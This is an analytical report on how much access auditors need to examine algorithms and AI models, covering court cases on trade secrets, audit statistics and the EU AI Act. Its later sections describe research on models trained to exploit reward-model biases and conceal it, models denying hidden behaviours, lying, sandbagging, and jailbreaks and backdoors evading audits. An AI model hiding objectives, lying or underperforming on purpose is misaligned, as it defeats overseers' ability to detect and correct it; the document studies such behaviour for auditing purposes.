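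Even if the second reply is right, it shows only that the code is of little use to the defence. It doesn't show that secrecy should override a need the defence has proved, so it doesn't refute Wexler's argument. The copying reply does address her argument directly, but there is some evidence against it. Courts have opened STRmix's code to defence experts under protective orders, and according to Forensic Magazine, its maker has never claimed a trade secret in court. STRmix still competes with TrueAllele. One company's experience doesn't settle the matter, but it makes it harder to believe that a confidential inspection ruins a business.

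Whether such an inspection does damage depends on what the secret is and who sees it. Nobody can memorise 170,000 lines of code, so TrueAllele's code keeps nearly all its value as long as no copy leaves the room. A short secret, such as the weights in a simple scoring formula or the name of an unusually good source of training data, is more vulnerable because an expert who later joined a competitor could hardly forget it. For such secrets, restricting who may look matters more than banning copies. Publication reveals a secret to every competitor at once, and no court can undo it.

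### A €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK used the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet said the algorithm was a trade secret and gave only limited explanations.

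An Austrian court ordered the company to explain the score. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets* reports that Vienna's city council then had to enforce the order, although Austrian law generally limited access where it could affect business secrets. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* points out that it need not hand over the algorithm. Most customers lose little by this. Someone in CK's position would probably learn more from being told which facts lowered the score than from a page of formulas.

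If the company believes that even the explanation would reveal a secret, it must send the contested material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's right to know against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the customer may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the Austrian rule that generally favoured secrecy was contrary to EU law, so the authority or court must weigh these interests case by case.

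Under a New Jersey protective order, someone working for the defendant examines the secret and looks for faults. In the EU procedure, an official or a judge examines it, and the customer may never see it. This is safer for the company, but the quality of the examination depends on the authority's staff, who have less reason to keep looking for faults and may not know how to read a scoring model. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the ruling will raise further questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and will place a heavier burden on the authorities.

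### xAI and disclosure to everyone

California's AB 2013 relies on public disclosure rather than an inspector. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to describe their training data on their websites. The description includes where the data came from, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer processed them. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect.

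xAI said in the complaint that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argued that developers invest heavily in finding good data, so forcing them to reveal it takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. xAI also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague.

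The argument that disclosure helps competitors copy a model is much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection, since xAI's competitors can read its website. But AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of the training data, not the data itself. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face". Knowing that a chatbot learned partly from public web pages and licensed news articles would hardly help anyone build a copy, though the name of an obscure but excellent dataset might.

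xAI didn't show that the law would require anything of the second kind. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had the right to sue, but its property claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI had to establish that what it would have to publish really was a trade secret. It's awkward to prove this in public without giving the secret away, but a company can ask to show a judge the details under seal.

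xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief on California's side, together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected the appeals court to rule before the end of the year. In the meantime xAI has to comply.

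### How much the stakes mattered

Judges did not consistently match the depth of access to the seriousness of the harm. Among the criminal defendants, Pickett got nearly everything, and the New Jersey judges gave his liberty as a main reason. But Anderson, who was sentenced to six and a half years, got no code, and Loomis got only his own scores and answers. In a dispute like CK's, over €10 a month, an official can end up examining the material a company most wants to hide.

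The software's influence on each case partly explains these different rulings. The sentencing judge said COMPAS made no difference to Loomis's sentence, whereas TrueAllele tied Pickett to a gun. But influence doesn't explain the ruling in Anderson's case, which depended on whether the gun was his. The legal question mattered more there. New Jersey gives defendants unusually broad access to evidence, and its judges had to decide whether computer scientists, as well as DNA experts, would accept TrueAllele. The federal judges had to decide only whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear about it.

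How much a developer must disclose seems to depend at least as much on the size of the audience as on the stakes. AB 2013 concerns systems that millions of people use, yet it requires only a summary, because whatever a developer tells the public it also tells its competitors. Pickett's experts could have the whole program because there were few of them and a judge could punish them for a leak. The same arrangement would have suited COMPAS, but the Wisconsin justices did not discuss it.

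## Is querying the model enough? The arguments and the experiments

The judges in the Anderson case thought that testing TrueAllele could replace reading its code, and the judges in Pickett's case did not. Researchers who study AI audits were similarly divided in two 2024 papers. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur argued that it is the right minimum, and that the need for anything more depends on what the auditor has to prove. Since then, several experiments have measured what auditors find with different kinds of access, and the results don't fully support either paper.

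### What queries miss

Casper and colleagues report that auditors can't reliably find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) by guessing which inputs to test. Many black-box attacks need large numbers of queries to estimate what an auditor with access to the model's weights could calculate directly.

Black-box and white-box searches also find different failures. People who try to break a chatbot usually write prompts in ordinary language, while a white-box search often produces gibberish that a human tester would almost never think of. A white-box auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, and if the model still behaves well, that is stronger evidence than good behaviour on any list of prompts.

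One of their examples partly supports the view that querying is enough. A white-box search on an open-source model produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with only black-box access to a proprietary model could use the same method, but she would find only the weaknesses it shares with the open-source model.

They next argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that none exists. Studying a model's internal calculations gives an auditor another source of evidence, as with the earlier test for whether a lender's model reconstructs ethnicity. It also helps an auditor check explanations. In the Austrian credit case, the company had to describe the procedure it actually applied, and an outsider would struggle to check such a description from scores alone. Asking a chatbot to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because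 language models' accounts of their reasoning tend not to match how they reached the answer.

Fine-tuning can restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove. In several studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor who only queries the model could therefore conclude that a dangerous ability is gone when it can still be restored. How much this matters depends on who could retrain the model. It is a serious concern if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or if the weights might leak, but a minor one for a scoring model that never leaves a bank's servers.

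Their last argument is for outside-the-box access. Auditors can see from a developer's internal test results which tests are still missing, and its code can save them weeks of work. Records of design decisions can show whether a fault came from a deliberate choice. The developer's staff can also help, because getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult and most of the people who are good at it work for AI companies. After the evaluation organisation METR tested one of Anthropic's models, the company wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach.

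Casper and colleagues also worry that a weak audit can falsely reassure the public and regulators, and that later rules may copy black-box audits if they become the norm. They don't claim that access alone is enough. In an appendix they list other reasons why audits fail, including too little money and computing power, a scope that leaves out important harms, and companies that shop around for a lenient auditor. They also concede that researchers couldn't yet explain in detail how the most advanced models work, so auditors given the weights may lack the tools to use them well.

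### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur start from the fact that outputs come from the product itself, whereas training data and procedures leave its behaviour uncertain. They then give four advantages of black-box access.

- **It exposes little.** The auditor sees neither the code nor the training data, which should calm worries about trade secrets, privacy and security.
- **It works in advance.** The auditor can try situations that have not happened yet, before the product goes on sale.
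- **It does not depend on the design.** One set of tests can serve many models, and still works after a developer replaces the architecture.
- **It suits AI.** To test a company's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them piles of invented applications, and they could behave better than usual while she watched. She can query a model thousands of times.

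The third advantage is probably the strongest. When Epic redesigned its sepsis alarm, hospitals could check the new version in the same way as the old one, while an auditor who specialised in reading the old formula would have had to start again.

The other advantages need qualifying. Cen and Alur point out that white-box access also works in advance. Black-box access exposes less than the other kinds, but outsiders have still used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of leading models. The results of a black-box audit match how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor's answers come from the model that customers use, and in most audits the company controls the connection. The fourth advantage, which includes a guarantee that the two will match, therefore claims too much. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

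Cen and Alur concede that querying a model leaves gaps. An auditor can't learn from it what the developers intended, which can matter in law, or whether they followed good practice. Developers don't learn from it how to fix a fault, and a person harmed by one decision may learn little from a test of the model's average behavior. To fill these gaps, Cen and Alur would add other information, such as the probabilities behind an answer or comparisons with similar open-source models. They think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

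The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum and say outright that it isn't enough for every purpose. They cite Casper and colleagues on how internal access helps in working out how to correct a fault. Neither paper supports publishing everything. But Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever people want closer scrutiny, whereas Cen and Alur would first ask what the auditor is trying to establish and how certain she has to be.

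### An audit as a hypothesis test

To answer that question, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the usual statistical method for deciding whether evidence contradicts a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If it is that the company complies with the rule, the auditor has to prove otherwise.

Suppose a rule requires the lender from the earlier example to approve men and women at the same rate, and the lender approves everyone in bands A to C. The auditor draws realistic applications for each group, submits them and compares the approval rates. Some difference will appear by chance even if the lender complies, so she needs a threshold for how large a difference counts as a violation. With a significance level of 5%, she accepts a 5% chance of accusing a lender that complies. Cen and Alur call this the tolerance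 of the audit, and it plays a role similar to the standard of proof in a trial. The audit's power is the chance that it catches a lender that breaks the rule, and auditors often aim for 80%.

These choices determine how many applications she has to submit. For each group, the number is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. If the lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, the auditor needs about 390 applications per group. If the rates are 50% and 45%, she needs about 1,565. (Those figures come from a slightly more exact version of the formula. The one above gives 385 and 1,561.) Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. Even so, a gap of a single percentage point takes about 39,000 applications per group, which she could submit within a day at one per second.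 For this kind of question, black-box access is cheap and good.

Testing pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex would take far fewer queries. If the model always gives the same answer to the same form, a single pair placed in different bands proves that it uses sex. But this test would not detect a model that ignores sex and penalises part-time work, which could still produce a large gap in approval rates between men and women.

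A stricter standard of proof requires more applications. Detecting the ten-point gap at a significance level of 1% takes about 570 per group. The comparison with a trial is also looser than it looks, because a 5% significance level is the chance of accusing an innocent lender, not the share of accused lenders who are innocent. If 10 of 100 lenders have a ten-point gap and the other 90 have none, the auditor catches 8 of the 10 on average and wrongly accuses 4 or 5 of the 90. More than a third of the lenders she accuses have then done nothing wrong. If she instead compares twenty pairs of groups at one lender that treats everyone alike, and the comparisons are independent, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level.

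The presumption also affects how a company behaves. With only 100 applications per group, the auditor would miss the ten-point gap about 70% of the time. A lender that the law presumes compliant therefore gains by giving her as little data as possible. Cen and Alur show that reversing the null hypothesis reverses this incentive. If the law presumes that the lender discriminates, the lender has a reason to supply plenty of data to show otherwise. It can't prove that its gap is exactly zero, only that the gap is small. A lender that approves half of each group would need about 1,700 applications per group to show that its gap is below five points, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

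A regulator could use this without addressing trade secrets. The lender would decide how much access to give, and the regulator would fail any lender that gave too little to show that its model was fair. But a small company with a fair model might fail because it couldn't afford to prove it.

The same reasoning shows when queries are not enough. Random samples can estimate an approval rate well because it is an average. Other rules concern the worst case, for example that a chatbot must never explain how to make a nerve agent. An auditor needs about three million random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on one input in a million, and a determined criminal would choose prompts deliberately. Cen and Alur's framework can express a rule of this kind, but random sampling is a poor way to test it. Casper and colleagues' argument about searching with the weights is strongest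 for such rules. Much of the disagreement between the two papers disappears when they are read as advice about different questions.

### Measuring what access adds

Cen returned to the subject in November 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied an auditor's access, data and compute. Data is the number of queries she can make or the number of recorded answers she has, and compute is the size of the program she uses to analyse them.

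The auditor in these experiments was a small neural network called a probe. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to do three auditing tasks, using examples with known answers, and then tested them on new examples. They repeated this 64 times for every combination of access, data and compute, with different random choices each time. They could then draw lines connecting the combinations that worked equally well, like contours on a map. If a line connects an auditor with the activations and little data to one with only outputs and plenty of data, access and data can substitute for each other.

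| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is a chatbot's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
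| Access, from least to most | Decision, raw score, three layers of activations | Decision, raw score, three layers of activations | Reply text, word probabilities, activations at six depths |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The outputs were nearly enough to estimate the fairness gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. Moving from the decision alone to all three layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where 0.10 is a gap of ten percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

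Internal access hardly helped even when the auditor had very few queries. With 4 or 10 queries, full access reduced the error by no more than 0.02. Even the largest budget, 100 queries, was small. By the earlier calculation, an auditor who simply counted approvals with 50 applications per group could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. A lender that refuses to reveal its model's activations but allows unlimited queries is therefore withholding little that matters to this particular audit.

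### When the company falsifies the answers

In the second task, the auditor can't trust the lender's answers. She submits one application, and the lender runs a different one through the model and reports that result as the answer to hers. To make the deception hard to spot, Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute that received the opposite decision with similar confidence and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible.

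Probes that saw only the decision had an AUROC (the measure used for the sepsis alarm) of 0.50, no better than a coin toss, however much data or compute they had, because an approval looks the same whichever application it belongs to. Averaged over all the data and compute budgets, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last layer of activations raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to roughly 0.69. That is much better than chance, but a real auditor would still make many mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

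Less careful deception was much easier to catch. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues substituted the most similar application with the opposite result, without trying to match the model's confidence. These substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the deception almost perfectly. Grey-box access may therefore catch only careless deception.

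The 0.50 comes from probes that judged one answer at a time. A black-box auditor who compared many answers might notice that the lender had rejected one applicant and approved another with a lower income and larger debts. She could also apply through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the lender, and compare those results with the official ones. Cen and Alur mention audits of online platforms in which researchers pose as users. The Michigan researchers had similar protection against falsified answers because they used scores that the sepsis alarm had produced during normal care, before anyone was checking it.

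An auditor who holds the weights can check even more simply, by running the application herself and comparing her result with the one the lender reported. She then only has to confirm that the lender really uses those weights, which may be possible with cryptographic proofs that don't expose the weights.

Falsified answers are a problem for Cen and Alur's fourth advantage, one that Cen herself helped to measure. If a company has a motive to cheat and controls the connection, black-box queries through it provide weak evidence, however many the company allows.

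### Catching a lie

The third task used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, which are real language models with public weights. Goyal and colleagues took transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies that other researchers had labelled as honest or as lies. In the main test, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city. Sometimes a hidden instruction tells the model to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model had that instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instruction.

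These are the average AUROCs for the four models with the largest probes.

| What the auditor has | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus activations at all six depths | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one layer of the model and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to any layer. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC. If those figures held for a commercial chatbot, its developer could give auditors one layer and keep the rest of the model closed without weakening this kind of test much. Compute mattered least, as a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC by at most 0.035.

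The averages hide large differences between models. Using only the reply text, small probes with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a regulator who had studied only Gemma might conclude that internal access was unnecessary. Mistral was also the exception to the main result, because a large supply of transcripts and word probabilities made up for missing activations on that model.

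The probes did much worse on lies they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on three other kinds, in which the model falsely denies knowing an answer after a user announces a harmful purpose, deliberately picks the wrong option, or gives a false description of itself. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. For the deliberately wrong options it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than chance.

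Deeper access sometimes made lie detection worse. On Llama's deliberately wrong options, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 when it also had all the activations. Training on more transcripts also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie for every probe that used activations. The probes had probably learned features of one situation. In the main test, the model had a hidden instruction to lie, and the activations may have revealed that instruction more than the lie. An auditor who reported the 0.99 would describe her test accurately but give a badly misleading impression of how well she could catch lies in general.

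### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input, and Goyal and colleagues generated the training data artificially. A real credit model has more inputs, messier data and an owner who may not cooperate. The fairness result should hold for larger models because it has a mathematical basis, but the exact figures for falsified answers are less likely to hold.

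The lie detection test used production-size models but only benchmark transcripts. The probes also needed examples already labelled as lies, which an auditor of a new model may not have. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better with the same resources, so their scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve.

Deeper access in these experiments meant only more activations for a fixed set of inputs. None of the probes could search for failures using the weights, fine-tune the model or read its training data. Casper and colleagues considered those uses the most valuable, so the results leave most of their case untested. Goyal and colleagues suggest studying weights and training data next.

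### Searching for an unknown fault

In all three tasks the auditor knew what she was looking for. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues tested a harder situation in an experiment published in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors, who didn't know what it was, to find it.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models overrate certain features of an answer, and the language model had learned to exploit these biases wherever it could. The experimenters also trained it not to reveal this. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, the teams used behavioural tests, tools for interpreting the model's internals and analysis of the training data.

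Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as direct evidence about access, since a team with the weights and training data succeeded and the team that could only query the model failed. But the team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered. The Google DeepMind paper reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. If so, the experiment supports outside-the-box access more than white-box access, though with four teams and one model the evidence is suggestive at best.

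No later study has repeated it exactly, but a larger one followed in February 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), including Marks, built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They trained the models to deny the behaviour when asked. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

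With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools were all black-box and raised the success rate to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. With the best one, a second AI model wrote many different openings of a text, the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered the activations to make a model more honest, reduced the success rate over all the models to 22.3%.

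This result challenges the view that opening the model matters most, but it has at least two other explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence which the agent then ignored or misunderstood, so a team of experts with more time might have done better with the same tools. The black-box tools also allowed more than an ordinary chat window, where a customer usually can't make a model continue raw text or dictate how its reply begins. A company that promises auditors "black-box access" might mean this broader access or only a chat window.

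None of the agent's tools gave it access to training data, so *AuditBench* doesn't test what seems to have helped Marks's teams most. A smaller experiment by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners gives reason not to expect too much from any kind of access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified one of five correctly using queries and some internal signals, and two of five once they could also train the models.

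### What this means for a rule based on risk

The experiments suggest that auditors would often get the wrong kind of access if it were set by risk alone, with black-box access for low-risk systems and white-box access for high-risk ones. Mortgage lending is high-risk because a biased model can deprive people of a home. But an auditor comparing approval rates would gain little from the model's activations, and should ask for more queries and a realistic set of applications. Film recommendation is low-risk, but if the operator might falsify its answers to an auditor, queries through the operator's own connection prove little.

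It makes more sense for risk to decide how sure the auditor has to be, and for her question to decide which evidence can make her that sure. In Cen and Alur's terms, risk would determine the error rates and who bears the burden of proof. A regulator could demand 95% power for a hospital alarm and accept 80% for a shopping assistant, or presume that a dangerous product is unsafe until its maker shows otherwise. There is now some quantitative support for the NTIA's point that the necessary access varies with the question.

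Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together, partly because this gives the two sides something to negotiate over. A company that refuses to reveal activations could offer more queries or more past records. These are an adequate substitute for measuring fairness gaps, and possibly a better one. They are only a partial substitute for detecting lies, and they don't help detect falsified answers unless the auditor can get the extra answers without the company's help. A company will offer whatever is least burdensome to it, so someone else should decide what counts as equivalent.

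Nobody has yet measured these rates of exchange on a closed commercial model. Doing so requires full access, which the negotiation is supposed to avoid. Researchers can measure them on open models, but the difference between Mistral and Gemma shows how inaccurate one model's figure could be for another.

There is still a case for giving auditors of the most dangerous systems deep access from the start. An auditor can only ask for the right evidence if she knows her question, and the worst faults may be ones that nobody has thought to ask about. Marks's teams didn't know what to look for, and the one with the narrowest access failed. A scheme of graded assurance, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI companies, could include an open-ended search at its higher grades. For most other systems, an auditor could start with queries and have the right to more access once she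 can name a question that she can't answer with them. Someone would have to judge those requests, and would need to know enough about AI models to tell a real need from a speculative search.

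## The EU AI Act: access that widens by legal class and by need

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already requires something like this. A system's legal class determines who has to check it before it goes on sale. Officials who investigate it later start with documents and data, and must justify any request for source code. Much of this does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

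### Two sets of classes

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

| Class | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people without their consent | Nobody may sell it |
| High-risk | A tool that ranks job applicants | Someone must assess it against the Act's requirements before sale |
| Transparency duties | A customer service chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
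| Everything else | A spam filter | No check |

An AI system can enter the high-risk class in two ways. The first is through product law, which applies if the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product already needs an outside check. The second is through Annex III of the Act, which lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement.

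A company may decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and exempt it from the high-risk class. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the company must still register the system in an EU database and keep a record of its reasoning that national authorities can request.

General-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, have no single use, so the Act classifies them separately. Every developer of such a model must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Margoni and King (2026) consider this proportionate because sensitive information goes to a few recipients in confidence and the public gets what it needs to hold companies to account.

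The Act puts the most capable models in a class with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

### Who checks a high-risk system before sale

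Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies assess their own systems without outside involvement in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, credit and policing. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation.

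Biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, can need an outside check. This depends on official technical standards, which define in detail what a good system looks like. A company that has fully applied them may assess itself or use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check products. If no such standards exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. A company with a credit-scoring tool may assess itself even if no standards exist.

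Manufacturers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law for that product, with the AI requirements added. In Europe a hospital alarm like Epic's would probably count as a medical device and need assessment by a notified body. But including AI in a product does not by itself require one. If the product law lets manufacturers rely on standards instead, they still can, as long as they also apply standards that cover all the AI requirements.

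The company normally chooses and pays the notified body, but a public authority assesses biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets a notified body read the technical documentation and, where relevant, gives it full access to the training, validation and test data. The body can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the company's. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, "after all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted" and have proved insufficient.

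### From documents to source code

National market surveillance authorities, which take unsafe products off the market, can investigate an AI system once it is on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them access in stages.

1. **Documents and data.** They get "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where this is "relevant and limited to what is necessary to fulfil their tasks". They can work remotely through an interface.
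2. **Checks.** They run whatever tests and audits this material allows.
3. **Source code.** They can have it on a reasoned request that meets two conditions. Access must be "necessary to assess the conformity" of the system with the high-risk requirements, and the checks based on the company's data and documents must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The "or" makes this test easier to meet than the one for notified bodies, because a regulator who can show early that the documents will not settle a question does not have to complete every remaining check.

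Cen and Alur would start with queries, which expose the least, but the Act first opens outside-the-box material, including the kind of training data that xAI went to court to keep secret. Marks's experiment lends the Act's order some support, since samples of the training data seem to have helped the teams most.

Source code is an odd final stage of access for a model that learned from data, because the code mostly contains instructions for training and running the model. Outsiders can learn little from it about what the weights do, as they found when Twitter released its recommendation code. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. The authorities keep their general powers over products on sale, and these may cover weights, but a notified body has a much clearer right to see the parameters.

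### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies when the developer's written information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The Commission's request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

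The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has since specified that those "further means" include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

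This would help a great deal against falsified answers, because the developer would not see the test queries and the evaluators could check whether customers get the same model.

When the Commission investigates a systemic risk, its access only has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the depth depends on what the evaluation is meant to find out, as the NTIA thought it should. The Commission can therefore get deep access to the models that could do the most damage without first exhausting lighter methods, whereas a national regulator investigating a suspicious credit-scoring system has to try those methods first.

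The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but does not choose one. These rules make the experts more independent than an auditor hired by the company, but could also exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, who often have such contracts.

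*Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires officials, notified bodies and experts to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and, explicitly, source code. Authorities may ask only for information that is "strictly necessary" to judge a system's risk and to use their powers. They must protect that information from intruders and delete it when they no longer need it. Companies thus have the kind of written promise that protected some of Monsanto's data. Margoni and King point out that the promise has limits, because EU trade secret law permits some disclosures in the public interest, such as those that reveal wrongdoing.

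### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but doesn't require them to bring in outsiders. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions.

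A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must have no known feature that would materially raise the risk. The company makes this judgement itself and has to justify it to the AI Office. A model that was on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider evaluated it, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception should rarely apply to new flagship models, since companies usually release those because they score higher.

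A company can also go ahead without the evaluation if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This is a sensible rule for a field with few evaluators, but it gives the company some freedom to be selective about whom it appoints.

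The evaluators should have "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, to activations, raw output scores, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Samwald and colleagues also want companies to give outside evaluators free access after a model's release and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A company normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

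In April 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission listed 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can choose how to demonstrate compliance and might argue that its internal tests are enough.

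### One CV-screening tool, two sets of duties

Suppose a small vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV and the job description to a large general-purpose model that the vendor rents from its developer.

Employment is one of the areas listed in Annex III, and the Act treats any system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles individuals, so the vendor can't exempt its tool from the high-risk rules. Once those rules apply, the vendor will have to write the documentation, check the data it used, assess the tool and register it, but no outsider has to examine the tool before employers start using it.

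The rented model gets more scrutiny if it has systemic risk, but mostly for dangers other than discrimination. The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. It lists discrimination only among the further risks that a developer should consider. An evaluator could therefore study the model's activations for 20 days without testing whether it underrates women who have taken a career break.

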